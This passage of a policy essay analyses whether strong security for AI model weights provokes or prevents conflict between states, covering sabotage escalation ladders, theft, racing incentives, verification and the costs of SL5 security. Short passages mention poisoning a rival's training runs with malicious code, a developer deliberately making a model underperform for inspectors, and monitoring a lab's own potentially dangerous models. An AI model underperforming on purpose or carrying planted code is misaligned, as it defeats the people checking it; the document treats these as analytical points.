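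A rival with few chips may be frightened even if it can steal models, because it would still work much more slowly than the leader. Delaney notes that China might be in this position. A rival that can build an equivalent model within a few months has less to fear from the leader's good security. The missile-shield argument therefore applies best to a state with plenty of chips but weak models.

The example makes attacking look too easy because it assumes the attack always works. If an attack had only a 50% chance of preventing the loss, attacking would make sense only if the rival's chance of losing were above 40%. The harm to the rival from attacking would also be far greater than 20 if the United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

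History gives this concern some support. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. The Soviet Union did not attack when President Reagan announced plans for a missile shield in 1983, but this is weak evidence against the concern because the shield was never close to working.

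### How secure weights differ from a missile shield

The comparison with a missile shield is flawed because securing a model's weights doesn't protect the data centre from missiles. A rival would have to attack before a shield was finished, since the shield would then stop its missiles. But a state that wanted to bomb the data centre could do so just as easily after the developer reached SL5.

So a rival that expects better security has a reason to rush the theft and hacking that the security would prevent. This would be more like the theft before a deadline described earlier than a sudden war. If the rival also rushed to launch missiles, it would be because it feared what the model could do. A superintelligence might, for instance, build a missile shield that works or find ways to locate nuclear submarines. Securing the weights could still add to that fear by leaving the rival without a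 copy.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal based on this fear, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that if one state tries to dominate through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because each side knows this, neither should try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

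The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project has to be credible without starting a war, so "Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible actions on an escalation ladder. States begin by spying, then move to covert sabotage and the theft of weights, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on power plants or data centres. The paper suggests keeping data centres away from cities so that a physical attack would kill fewer people.

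The security advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on who the thief is. The paper calls it "implausible" that developers could secure their weights against a superpower, and argues that trying to do so would raise the risk of escalation. But it wants developers to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to guard against insiders. Its MAIM argument therefore counts against the highest level on RAND's scale, but not against the lower ones.

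They compare this restraint to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks also mentions the Open Skies Treaty, which let states inspect each other from the air. He thinks protecting a developer's information from a superpower would take many years and make the developer less competitive, since it might have to dismiss its Chinese staff or require security clearances for everyone. He says he is describing a possible future and does not believe China is already thinking this way.

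Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later came close to making the missile-shield argument themselves in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They wrote that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of both sabotaging its rivals' models and stealing the best ones. Russia is a poor example of a country that the chance to steal models could reassure, because it lacks the chips to do much with a stolen model, so the option of sabotage would matter more to it.

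MAIM and the missile-shield argument both count against SL5, but they depend on different vulnerabilities in the developer's project. In the missile-shield argument, peace depends on the rival being able to keep up by stealing the model. MAIM depends on the rival being able to disable the project, so that neither side gets a superintelligence. If a developer made its weights impossible to steal but left its power supply exposed, the rival could no longer keep up through theft, but MAIM would be largely unaffected.

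### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Some critics doubt that states could tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group worried about superintelligence, warns instead that AI could improve itself so quickly, in days or weeks, that rivals would have no time to react.

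Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years for that process, and that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. The second point is fair, but it also means that a defence that hides a project from rivals may frighten them, even if the developer only meant to stop thieves.

Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state loses its project whether it gives in or a rival destroys the project, so it might as well carry on. The forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to continue would have to spend money hardening its project, which would slow it down.

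They add that if such a state ignored warnings and hardened its project anyway, its rivals would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. This is the most troubling part of the proposal for supporters of weight security, because a developer might adopt SL5 to keep out spies, and a rival that accepted this reasoning could treat the new defences as evidence of a bid for dominance.

A third criticism concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize, V*, that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

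V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of making the attempt. With invented values of 10 for I and 1,000 for D, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed is worthwhile if the prize is at least about 122. If the chance of success is 10%, the prize has to be at least 9,100. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make waiting safe, because they lower π.

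The paper argues that a race to AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks, has no such protection. Whoever finishes second is dominated, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never meant to work through retaliation, since states would sabotage a project before it succeeded. That answers the objection but gives up an advantage of retaliation, which is that a state can wait until it is attacked. A state that relies on prevention has to act on a guess.

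### How likely is an attack?

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives his own probability for each.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

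Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as described. The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This is the danger raised in the missile-shield argument, though an attack here could be a cyberattack or other sabotage as well as a missile strike.

Theft affects the second step most. Delaney lists the ability to steal unsecured weights as one reason China might not attack, because the United States might never gain a large lead if China could keep stealing them while AI was rapidly improving. If perfect security raised the second figure from 60% to 75%, for example, the chance of an attack without an American retreat would rise from 17% to 21%. Nobody knows how large this effect really is, and Delaney doesn't estimate it.

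His conclusion about security depends on whether one prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. He argues that someone who prefers MAIM should not pursue what he calls "cybersecurity level 5", because weaker security lets rivals see more and makes their cyberattacks more effective, so they have less need for missiles. If one prefers the race, he recommends hardening data centres and threatening severe retaliation. The choice depends partly on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, and on how one compares a future dominated by the United States with one it shares with China.

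### If hackers cannot get in, missiles still can

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state could stop them only by threatening missile strikes. The paper calls this "a dangerously unstable situation".

We can add sabotage to the earlier example to see when this happens. Suppose covert sabotage costs the rival 6 and halves its chance of losing. An attack still costs 20 and always works.

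| Chance of losing | Choice if sabotage is possible | Choice if security blocks sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.15 | Sabotage | Wait |
| 0.25 | Sabotage | Attack |
| 0.4 | Attack | Attack |

Blocking sabotage makes a mildly worried rival give up, but it pushes a more worried one towards a missile attack. Whether better security makes the world safer therefore depends on how worried the rival is. That can change quickly as models improve, so a defence that keeps the peace one year might make an attack more likely a few years later.

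A developer can, to some extent, guard against theft without also blocking sabotage. A cap on outgoing data makes weights harder to steal but does nothing to stop an intruder from deleting them, while an isolated network hampers both theft and sabotage. If the risk of escalation comes mostly from blocking sabotage, capping outgoing data should be less provocative than isolating the network.

But security too weak to stop theft also leaves a developer open to sabotage. An intruder with hidden access to a developer's systems could steal the current model and then damage the training of the next one. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own models. The Stuxnet attack on Iran and Volt Typhoon's infiltration of American infrastructure suggest that states value hidden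 access for disruption as well as spying.

Theft might accompany sabotage instead of replacing it, because a thief that has copied a model can gain a lead by damaging the original. A rival with no copy and no project of its own has less reason to do this. Tolerating theft for the sake of peace therefore depends on the hope that the thief won't also commit sabotage.

### The dilemma for a country in the lead

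Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, put the problem as a dilemma for the United States. If espionage works, its rivals may keep pace with its superintelligence project. If espionage fails, the project may provoke military intervention. They see only three ways for the country to race without a significant risk of war:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do.
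- It hides how far it has got.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning.

They consider the first incompatible with the usual reason for racing, that rivals are racing too. The second is unlikely because such a project would need enormous, visible data centres. The third would mean a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Poor security for model weights could produce that third situation, so it would keep the peace by removing the lead that supporters of delay want to use for testing and caution.

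Very strong security could also make an attack easier. Katzke and Futerman argue that extreme security measures would probably concentrate AI development in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which players who had fallen behind regularly started direct military conflicts. This is some evidence that attacking appeals to people who are behind, although players in a game don't face real consequences.

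They propose an agreement not to build superintelligence. They call the choice a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Their payoff table gives 2 to a state that holds back while the other races and 0 to the one that races. This contradicts their text and looks like a slip, so the version below swaps the two figures.

| A state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
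|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will also hold back. This supports the claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But in the table, holding back while the rival races is only slightly worse than both sides racing. If it meant conquest, with a payoff of −100, the state would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would hold back.

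The ability to steal could help here as insurance. If a state that caught its rival cheating could copy the rival's model and cut its loss from 100 to 10, it would need to be only about 58% sure before agreeing to hold back. On this view, perfect weight security makes an agreement harder to reach unless inspections also improve.

### Could spying reassure a rival instead?

A state can watch its rival's project without copying the model. Hendrycks suggests that one unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging service, could let China see most of what American developers were doing. Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic gives his claim some support, because the researchers reached Slack messages but not the weights.

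Governments could also agree to monitor each other's AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja propose checking where chips are and having AI systems inspect data centres. States usually resist inspections for fear of giving away other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be manageable for superintelligence, particularly if states kept the computers that train it separate from those that run military AI. An inspector could confirm the size and purpose of a training run without handling the weights.

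This answers part of the objection. Pruet and colleagues note that poor awareness of a rival's activities can raise fears that invite a first strike, and inspections would reduce those fears. But neither inspections nor spying could replace the reassurance that theft gives if they showed the rival that it was losing. In the theory of preventive war, a state may attack because it has correctly judged that it will soon be weaker, and a better view of the other side's progress could make it more certain of this.

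### Theft can provoke a conflict too

Stealing a model may reassure the thief, but it may also alarm the victim. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang place weight theft at the same level of their escalation ladder as covert sabotage, so even they treat it as more hostile than ordinary spying. In *AI 2027*, the American president orders cyberattacks on China's leading AI project in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2.

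Theft can also give the victim a reason to attack preventively. A country whose best model has been stolen may fear that the thief will overtake it, and attack while it is still ahead. Theft can therefore reduce the thief's reason to attack while increasing the victim's, but the missile-shield argument covers only the first effect.

Once another state has stolen a model, criminals or terrorists may also find it easier to steal, because they could take it from either the state or the developer. This is awkward for anyone who accepts theft by superpowers but wants to keep dangerous models from everyone else.

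### What happened in 2026

States attacked data centres in 2026, during wars that were not about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon later said it could not restore the data held only at two of the sites. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, whose American chips Russia will struggle to replace. According to the article, the loss will probably have little effect on the global AI race because Russia was already so far behind.

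Iran has made official threats too. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reported in October that the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had threatened to attack these targets if the war escalated sharply again. i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reported that Iran's top security official told CNN in late November that Iran would target AI facilities under construction in the region. Iran presented these threats as part of its war with the United States, and they don't suggest that it was reacting to a model it had failed to steal.

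No public report appears to describe a state sabotaging another country's frontier AI project to stop it from getting ahead, and neither China nor the United States appears to have officially threatened to attack the other's data centres for that reason. This could mean that neither government is frightened enough yet. It could also mean that sabotage has happened covertly, since a damaged training run could look like an ordinary technical failure.

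The attacks still weaken one reason for thinking MAIM unlikely. Delaney argued that strikes on civilian AI projects were far outside normal behaviour between states, but data centres are now ordinary targets in at least two wars, neither of them between nuclear powers. He also thought a war over Taiwan could change what is normal, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

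Some American analysts have begun to discuss intervening to stop China from developing AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might do so. In the press, Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) went further and presented the report as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centres. CNAS does not speak for the US government, so its advice is not an official threat.

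The same report recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. CNAS thus treats intervention as an option before a rival succeeds and theft as an option afterwards. If governments think the same way, being able to steal a finished model might not stop them from attacking an unfinished one. The report also notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

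## Does weak security discourage racing?

Strong security could frighten a rival, but it also gives the leading side more reason to hurry. If nobody can steal a finished model, whoever finishes first keeps the whole benefit. Some critics of delaying theft therefore think protecting the weights could speed up the race it is meant to slow.

The argument depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0 when the weights are secure, so each side is racing for a difference of 100. If the loser can steal the model, the winner might keep 50 and the loser might get 40. The difference is then only 10, so each side has little reason to take risks to win.

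In one online version of the argument, better security plausibly gives states more incentive to race, but it might still do more good than harm. Another version concerns investors. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for it. If theft were impossible, investors would spend heavily, because the first company or country to build a very powerful model could dominate everyone else. Each improvement in security moves the world closer to the second case.

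### How much would a smaller prize slow the race?

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. A company slows down only if an extra month would reduce that risk by at least a certain amount:

required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies and r is their monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies and Gan's other figures, the required reduction is about 8.3% a month, of which the prize accounts for 7.5%.

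The table shows how long the companies take to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, full prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize cut by two-thirds | 29 months | 49% |
| Three companies, no reward for being early | 55 months | 12% |
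| Companies follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies, full prize | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies, full prize | 15 months | 81% |

(Gan calculated the second row for a race in which being early matters half as much. Cutting the prize by two-thirds halves π, which has the same effect in the formula.)

The first four rows support the critics. Gan also finds that if all companies published their research at once, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Theft is a poor substitute for publication because the thief gets the model late and may not get the research behind it.

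The last two rows weaken the critics' argument. If a theft brings another serious competitor to the frontier, each company has more reason to hurry, though a thief with few chips would add less pressure.

These figures only illustrate how the argument could work. Gan assumed a racing speed for the companies, chose κ to match it, and took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

A model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology gives a similar result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, assume that each state chooses how much to invest in safety, which slows it down. The winner gets 1 if nothing goes wrong, the loser gets 1 − η, and both get 0 in a disaster. If neither state knows its own ability, each chooses a level of safety

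s = μ / (2η × [F(μ) − F(0)])

up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is the highest ability a state could have, and the term in brackets depends on how much a small advantage improves its odds. Halving η, the cost of losing, therefore doubles the investment in safety. In the invented example, theft leaves the loser with 80% as much as the winner, so η falls from 1 to 0.2 and each state invests up to five times as much.

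However, this assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's own carelessness matters. A theft would make it matter more, because the loser would then have a powerful model. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of such races, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, which it could do by stealing the model.

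### Habryka and Greenblatt's disagreement

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made two arguments against strong security in a discussion there with tlevin, a funder of AI policy work. The first was that a state that can steal its rival's model can also check what the rival has. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, each invests more to be safe, and the other notices and does the same. Habryka compared knowing what a rival has to knowing how many nuclear weapons an opponent has, which can stop both sides from building more out of fear.

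Habryka's second argument was that a developer has less reason to race to build a model if it expects rivals to copy it almost immediately. He thought this benefit was smaller than the benefit of being able to check. He guessed that the best stable outcome would be for major countries to have access to each other's models, but said he really did not know whether hardening models against theft would make the race better or worse.

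tlevin replied that counting an opponent's warheads does not give you any warheads, whereas stealing a model gives you the model, which can then help you build a better one. A country with several thousand warheads also gains little from more of them, but a country that stopped improving its AI might fall dangerously behind. Habryka agreed that the spread of models that can do AI research was an important argument for security. He expected chips to matter more than weights, though, which would make the comparison with nuclear weapons closer.

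Ryan Greenblatt objected that Habryka was comparing the wrong options. He argued that companies will have commercial reasons to build the first model that greatly speeds up AI research, and that the risk of theft will not deter them. He then expects the sequence described earlier, in which China steals the model before the US government secures the developer. In his view, the choice is therefore between strong security before the theft and strong security after it.

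In terms of the invented example, late security combines the worst features of the other two cases.

| Security | Difference between winning and losing | Rival's position |
|---|---|---|
| Strong from the start | 100 | Has to build its own model |
| Always weak | 10 | Can steal each new model |
| Strong only after a theft | 100 | Close behind, with a stolen model |

In the last case, the leader has the full prize to race for and a rival close enough to win it. Greenblatt thinks that if the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a bigger lead, a better negotiating position and probably more time before anyone built a superintelligence. He accepts that a developer with no strong security prepared might have to pause to install it, which would slow the race. But he doubts this would happen, and he would rather pause later, when very capable AI is available to help.

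Habryka answered that strong security probably wouldn't be achieved. He argued that protecting weights from states would be unprecedented, because attackers have an overwhelming advantage against anything connected to the internet or accessible to thousands of people. He expected models in use to be both.

If he is right, Greenblatt's late-security case never happens. The argument that security encourages racing also becomes much weaker, because defences that states can always defeat do little to protect the rewards of winning. Trying to build them would waste money without making the race much worse.

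Some specialists are more hopeful. A former member of Anthropic's security team argues in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the problem can be solved with some work. In May 2025, the task force that Thiergart co-leads had about 40 members and aimed to make SL5 available to American developers by spring 2028. If AI that can replace the best human AI researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, SL5 would come too late, much as Greenblatt fears.

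### What a thief learns about its rival

Habryka's first argument depends on better information calming a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it can do the opposite, because states cut back on safety to win when they learn they are close. States compete less if they learn they are far apart. On balance, public knowledge of both sides' abilities is safer than each side knowing only its own, except when a small lead is likely to decide the race.

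Uncertainty about a rival's progress can drive a race. The United States pressed on with the Manhattan Project partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. In Perry World House's collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a related point about AI. She thinks much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody is sure who has what, so states are more likely to miscalculate.

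But a thief that was far behind becomes a close competitor by stealing the model, and information is most dangerous in a close race. Seeing the model may reassure the thief, but a developer that discovers the theft has new reason to worry. Even the thief can't be sure that the developer has no better model elsewhere.

### Showing a rival the model instead

A developer could let a rival government query its best model without handing over the weights. The rival could then test the model, but would have to trust that the developer had not deliberately made it perform badly or held back a better one. Habryka thought that if someone solved this problem, such access would provide much of the benefit of theft, though it would not weaken the incentive to sprint. He suspected it would be hard to prove which model was strongest without leaking information.

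Greenblatt thought that good enough checks were possible with considerable effort, and that spies might provide them anyway. Inspectors could check computing power as well as the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss large systems that a state runs in secret, including for hacking or unsafe research. Inspectors could use sensors on AI chips to account for how the chips are used. If they could account for 95% of a country's chips, for example, any secret project would have to fit on the other 5% or on chips they did not know about. This would limit how much better a secret model was likely to be, though it would not prove that no better model existed.

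*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends other methods that rely on people, namely interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which can test many kinds of claim. It also suggests keeping weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitoring everything the data centre does. Inspectors cannot monitor every copy of a model if some have been stolen. So weak security lets a rival check what the developer has, but makes it harder for anyone to check how the rival uses the stolen model.

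Outside evaluators could also work inside the companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can agree to advance only as fast as safety research does. If either can hide its progress for L months, it can gain a lead of L × (1 − g) months of full-speed progress, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed. With a four-month delay and safety research at half speed, a firm that cheats gains two months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay and make restraint easier to sustain. Anthropic accepted this kind of scrutiny in an 11-week assessment by METR, but letting in a foreign government's inspectors would be a much bigger step.

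*Implications of the AI security gap* argues that a developer cannot give many people broad access to its latest models without greatly increasing the security risk. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, make a similar argument about arms control. They think it is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger the country that allows it.

The amount of monitoring needed also depends on how close the rival is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes an agreement unworkable from the start. A rival that had stolen the leader's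 model would be even closer, so a theft that seemed reassuring at first could make a later agreement harder to enforce.

A leading country could make losing the race less harmful to the country behind by sharing something other than the dangerous model. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The country behind can still resume racing if the leader breaks its word, so neither side needs perfect monitoring. But when the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

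### What investors and governments have done

Investment is the clearest evidence against the idea that weak security discourages racing. Dean estimates that OpenAI was at about SL2 at the end of 2024, so a state could probably have stolen its weights. A few months later, OpenAI raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building AGI.

Investors may have had little reason to worry about theft by states. A government that keeps a stolen model for its own research does not take the developer's customers, and, as Banerjee argued, it would probably lose money if it tried to sell access. A public leak would hurt the developer's profits much more, but a spy agency would be unlikely to publish the weights. (Someone who wants to discourage investment could instead propose a heavy tax on AI, which would not put a dangerous model in anyone else's hands.)

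For governments, the prize argument should be stronger, because theft by a rival state directly reduces their advantage. Yet the American government has not slowed down. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, as Gan points out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead and letting the companies police themselves. Days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the president had turned down cooperation with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

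Developers do not seem to treat the risk of theft as a reason to stop competing either. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must stay ahead, and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

None of this shows what would have happened with better security. The companies and the government might have raced even harder if they had been sure of keeping their models. But weak security has clearly not been enough to stop them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a series of games simulating an AI race. Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in these games, yet good outcomes almost always required the competitors to coordinate.

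The nuclear arms race also gives little reason to expect a country to race less after its technology is stolen. The United States went on to build the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet Union had copied its atomic bomb.

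## What does delay cost, and when is it worth buying?

Measures that slow a thief usually also slow the developer's own researchers. If they slow the researchers too much, the developer loses more of its lead than it would have lost to theft.

Brundage describes several ways this can happen. Restricting access to a model's weights leaves fewer employees able to help improve the model. Splitting research into compartments means fewer people see each problem. Staff already dislike using company phones, and they would like a ban on electronics in the office even less. Most measures have small effects, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive. Brundage thinks no company could accept security that halved its research speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. Requiring security clearances might destroy the lead, because so many essential staff at American developers are not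 US citizens.

### The price in months

Suppose a set of measures slows research by 10% for a year. The developer makes 10.8 months of progress instead of 12, a loss of 1.2 months. If the measures also delay a theft by three months, and the rival could not have caught up sooner by itself, the lead grows by 1.8 months.

The time lost to a slowdown matters more when the rival is close behind. In the earlier example, perfect security gains one month against a rival with a three-month catch-up lag and five months against a rival with a seven-month lag. The table subtracts the time lost over a year's slowdown from those gains.

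| Slowdown for a year | Progress lost | Change in lead if the lag is 3 months | Change in lead if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | +0.4 months | +4.4 months |
| 10% | 1.2 months | −0.2 months | +3.8 months |
| 20% | 2.4 months | −1.4 months | +2.6 months |
| 50% | 6 months | −5 months | −1 month |

If a rival is three months behind, even perfect security isn't worthwhile when it slows research by more than about 8%. That limit rises to about 42% if the rival is seven months behind.

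A company also has to worry about its American competitors. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company that lost 1.2 months could fall behind a competitor even if the United States as a whole gained on China. According to a 2025 proposal published by IFP, a developer also bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft. Both problems would shrink if every American developer adopted the same measures. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, partly because it might fall behind if it acted alone.

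### What would high security cost?

No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much protecting its models from states would slow its research. Estimates of the money and time required are rough. In a 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. IFP's proposal estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

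The most detailed plan is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the task force that Thiergart co-leads. Its goal is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, a looser target than the spring 2028 date set a year earlier. Under the draft, researchers would work on a network with no outside connections, in rooms without wireless devices. Any program would have to be tested and digitally signed before it could run next to the weights. The amount of data sent between sites would be capped, and developers would have to carry anything over the cap on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

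OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) provides the best recent evidence of how much time and computing power tighter controls take. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the inference (the running of models) that it covered. With a fixed number of chips, the company could therefore do about 17% less of the monitored work. OpenAI described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

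OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models, after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. But Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against a misbehaving model overlap substantially with defences against a state. A developer that has to isolate its models anyway has already done some of the work of protecting them from theft.

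Some measures also burden developers much less than others. Anthropic found that capping outgoing data forced it to learn how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders. By contrast, Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much to be practical.

The biggest drawback of strict security in future may be losing AI's help with research. In *Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal post, a researcher at Apollo Research expects it to limit how researchers can use the newest models in their own work. If AI makes a developer's research 1.7 times as fast, as the earlier estimate for Anthropic suggests, losing that help entirely would slow it by 41%. To try to avoid this, the draft standard lets models run research experiments inside the isolated network.

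The same post predicts that safety research will suffer more than other research, because much of it consists of experiments on the most powerful model available. That weakens the main argument for delay. If security measures slowed safety research by 40%, a five-month lead would allow only as much of it as three months did before. The post still concludes that the added security is worth the slowdown. To address the problem, OpenAI moved safety work into its new secure environments first.

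### Paying later

A developer can lose less research time by preparing strong security in advance and switching it on later. According to IFP's proposal, developing the tools does not in itself slow AI research. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A 10% slowdown sets research back 3.6 months if it lasts three years, but 1.2 months if it lasts only for the final year. The developer would still have to decide six months before it had a model that needed the protection.

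SL5 may already be possible for data centres that run finished models. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that people could now build such centres to this standard. The centres would need limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits might suit a government that wants to run one model securely, but they would badly hamper researchers who change their software every day. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

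### How long does a barrier have to hold?

In physical security, one test of whether a barrier is worth its cost is whether it holds long enough for someone to respond. The blog post *Where in the World is Winn Schwartau?* (2005) explains that Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates safes by how long they take to break into. A bank needs its safe to stay shut only until the police arrive.

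Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied the idea to computers. His rule is that a system is secure if

P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack and R is how long it takes to respond. In an article on the method, Schwartau gives the example of a jeweller's window that breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. The alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, which leaves the robbers 121 seconds to grab what they can.

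Companies have often failed this test. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) analyzed a public database of security incidents. In the 150 cases with exact figures, victims took an average of 198 days to discover an attack. Only five cases recorded exactly how long it took for data to start leaving, and the times ranged from two days to two months. In every case where both times were known exactly, data left before the victim noticed.

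Five cases are very few, and model weights are easier to protect than most data because the file is so large. Half of a model probably won't work, so if the transfer is slow, the developer has until near the end of it to step in.

In the earlier example, a cap on outgoing data increased the time to copy a two-terabyte file from two months to twenty months. Suppose a thief is equally likely to be found on any day, and half of thieves stay hidden for at least 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases. The table shows the developer's chance of stopping the transfer before it finishes.

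| Time needed to copy the file | Developer responds at once | Response takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 29% | 16% |
| 20 months | 97% | 96% |
| 38 days (20 months, but with the file compressed sixteenfold) | 19% | 4% |

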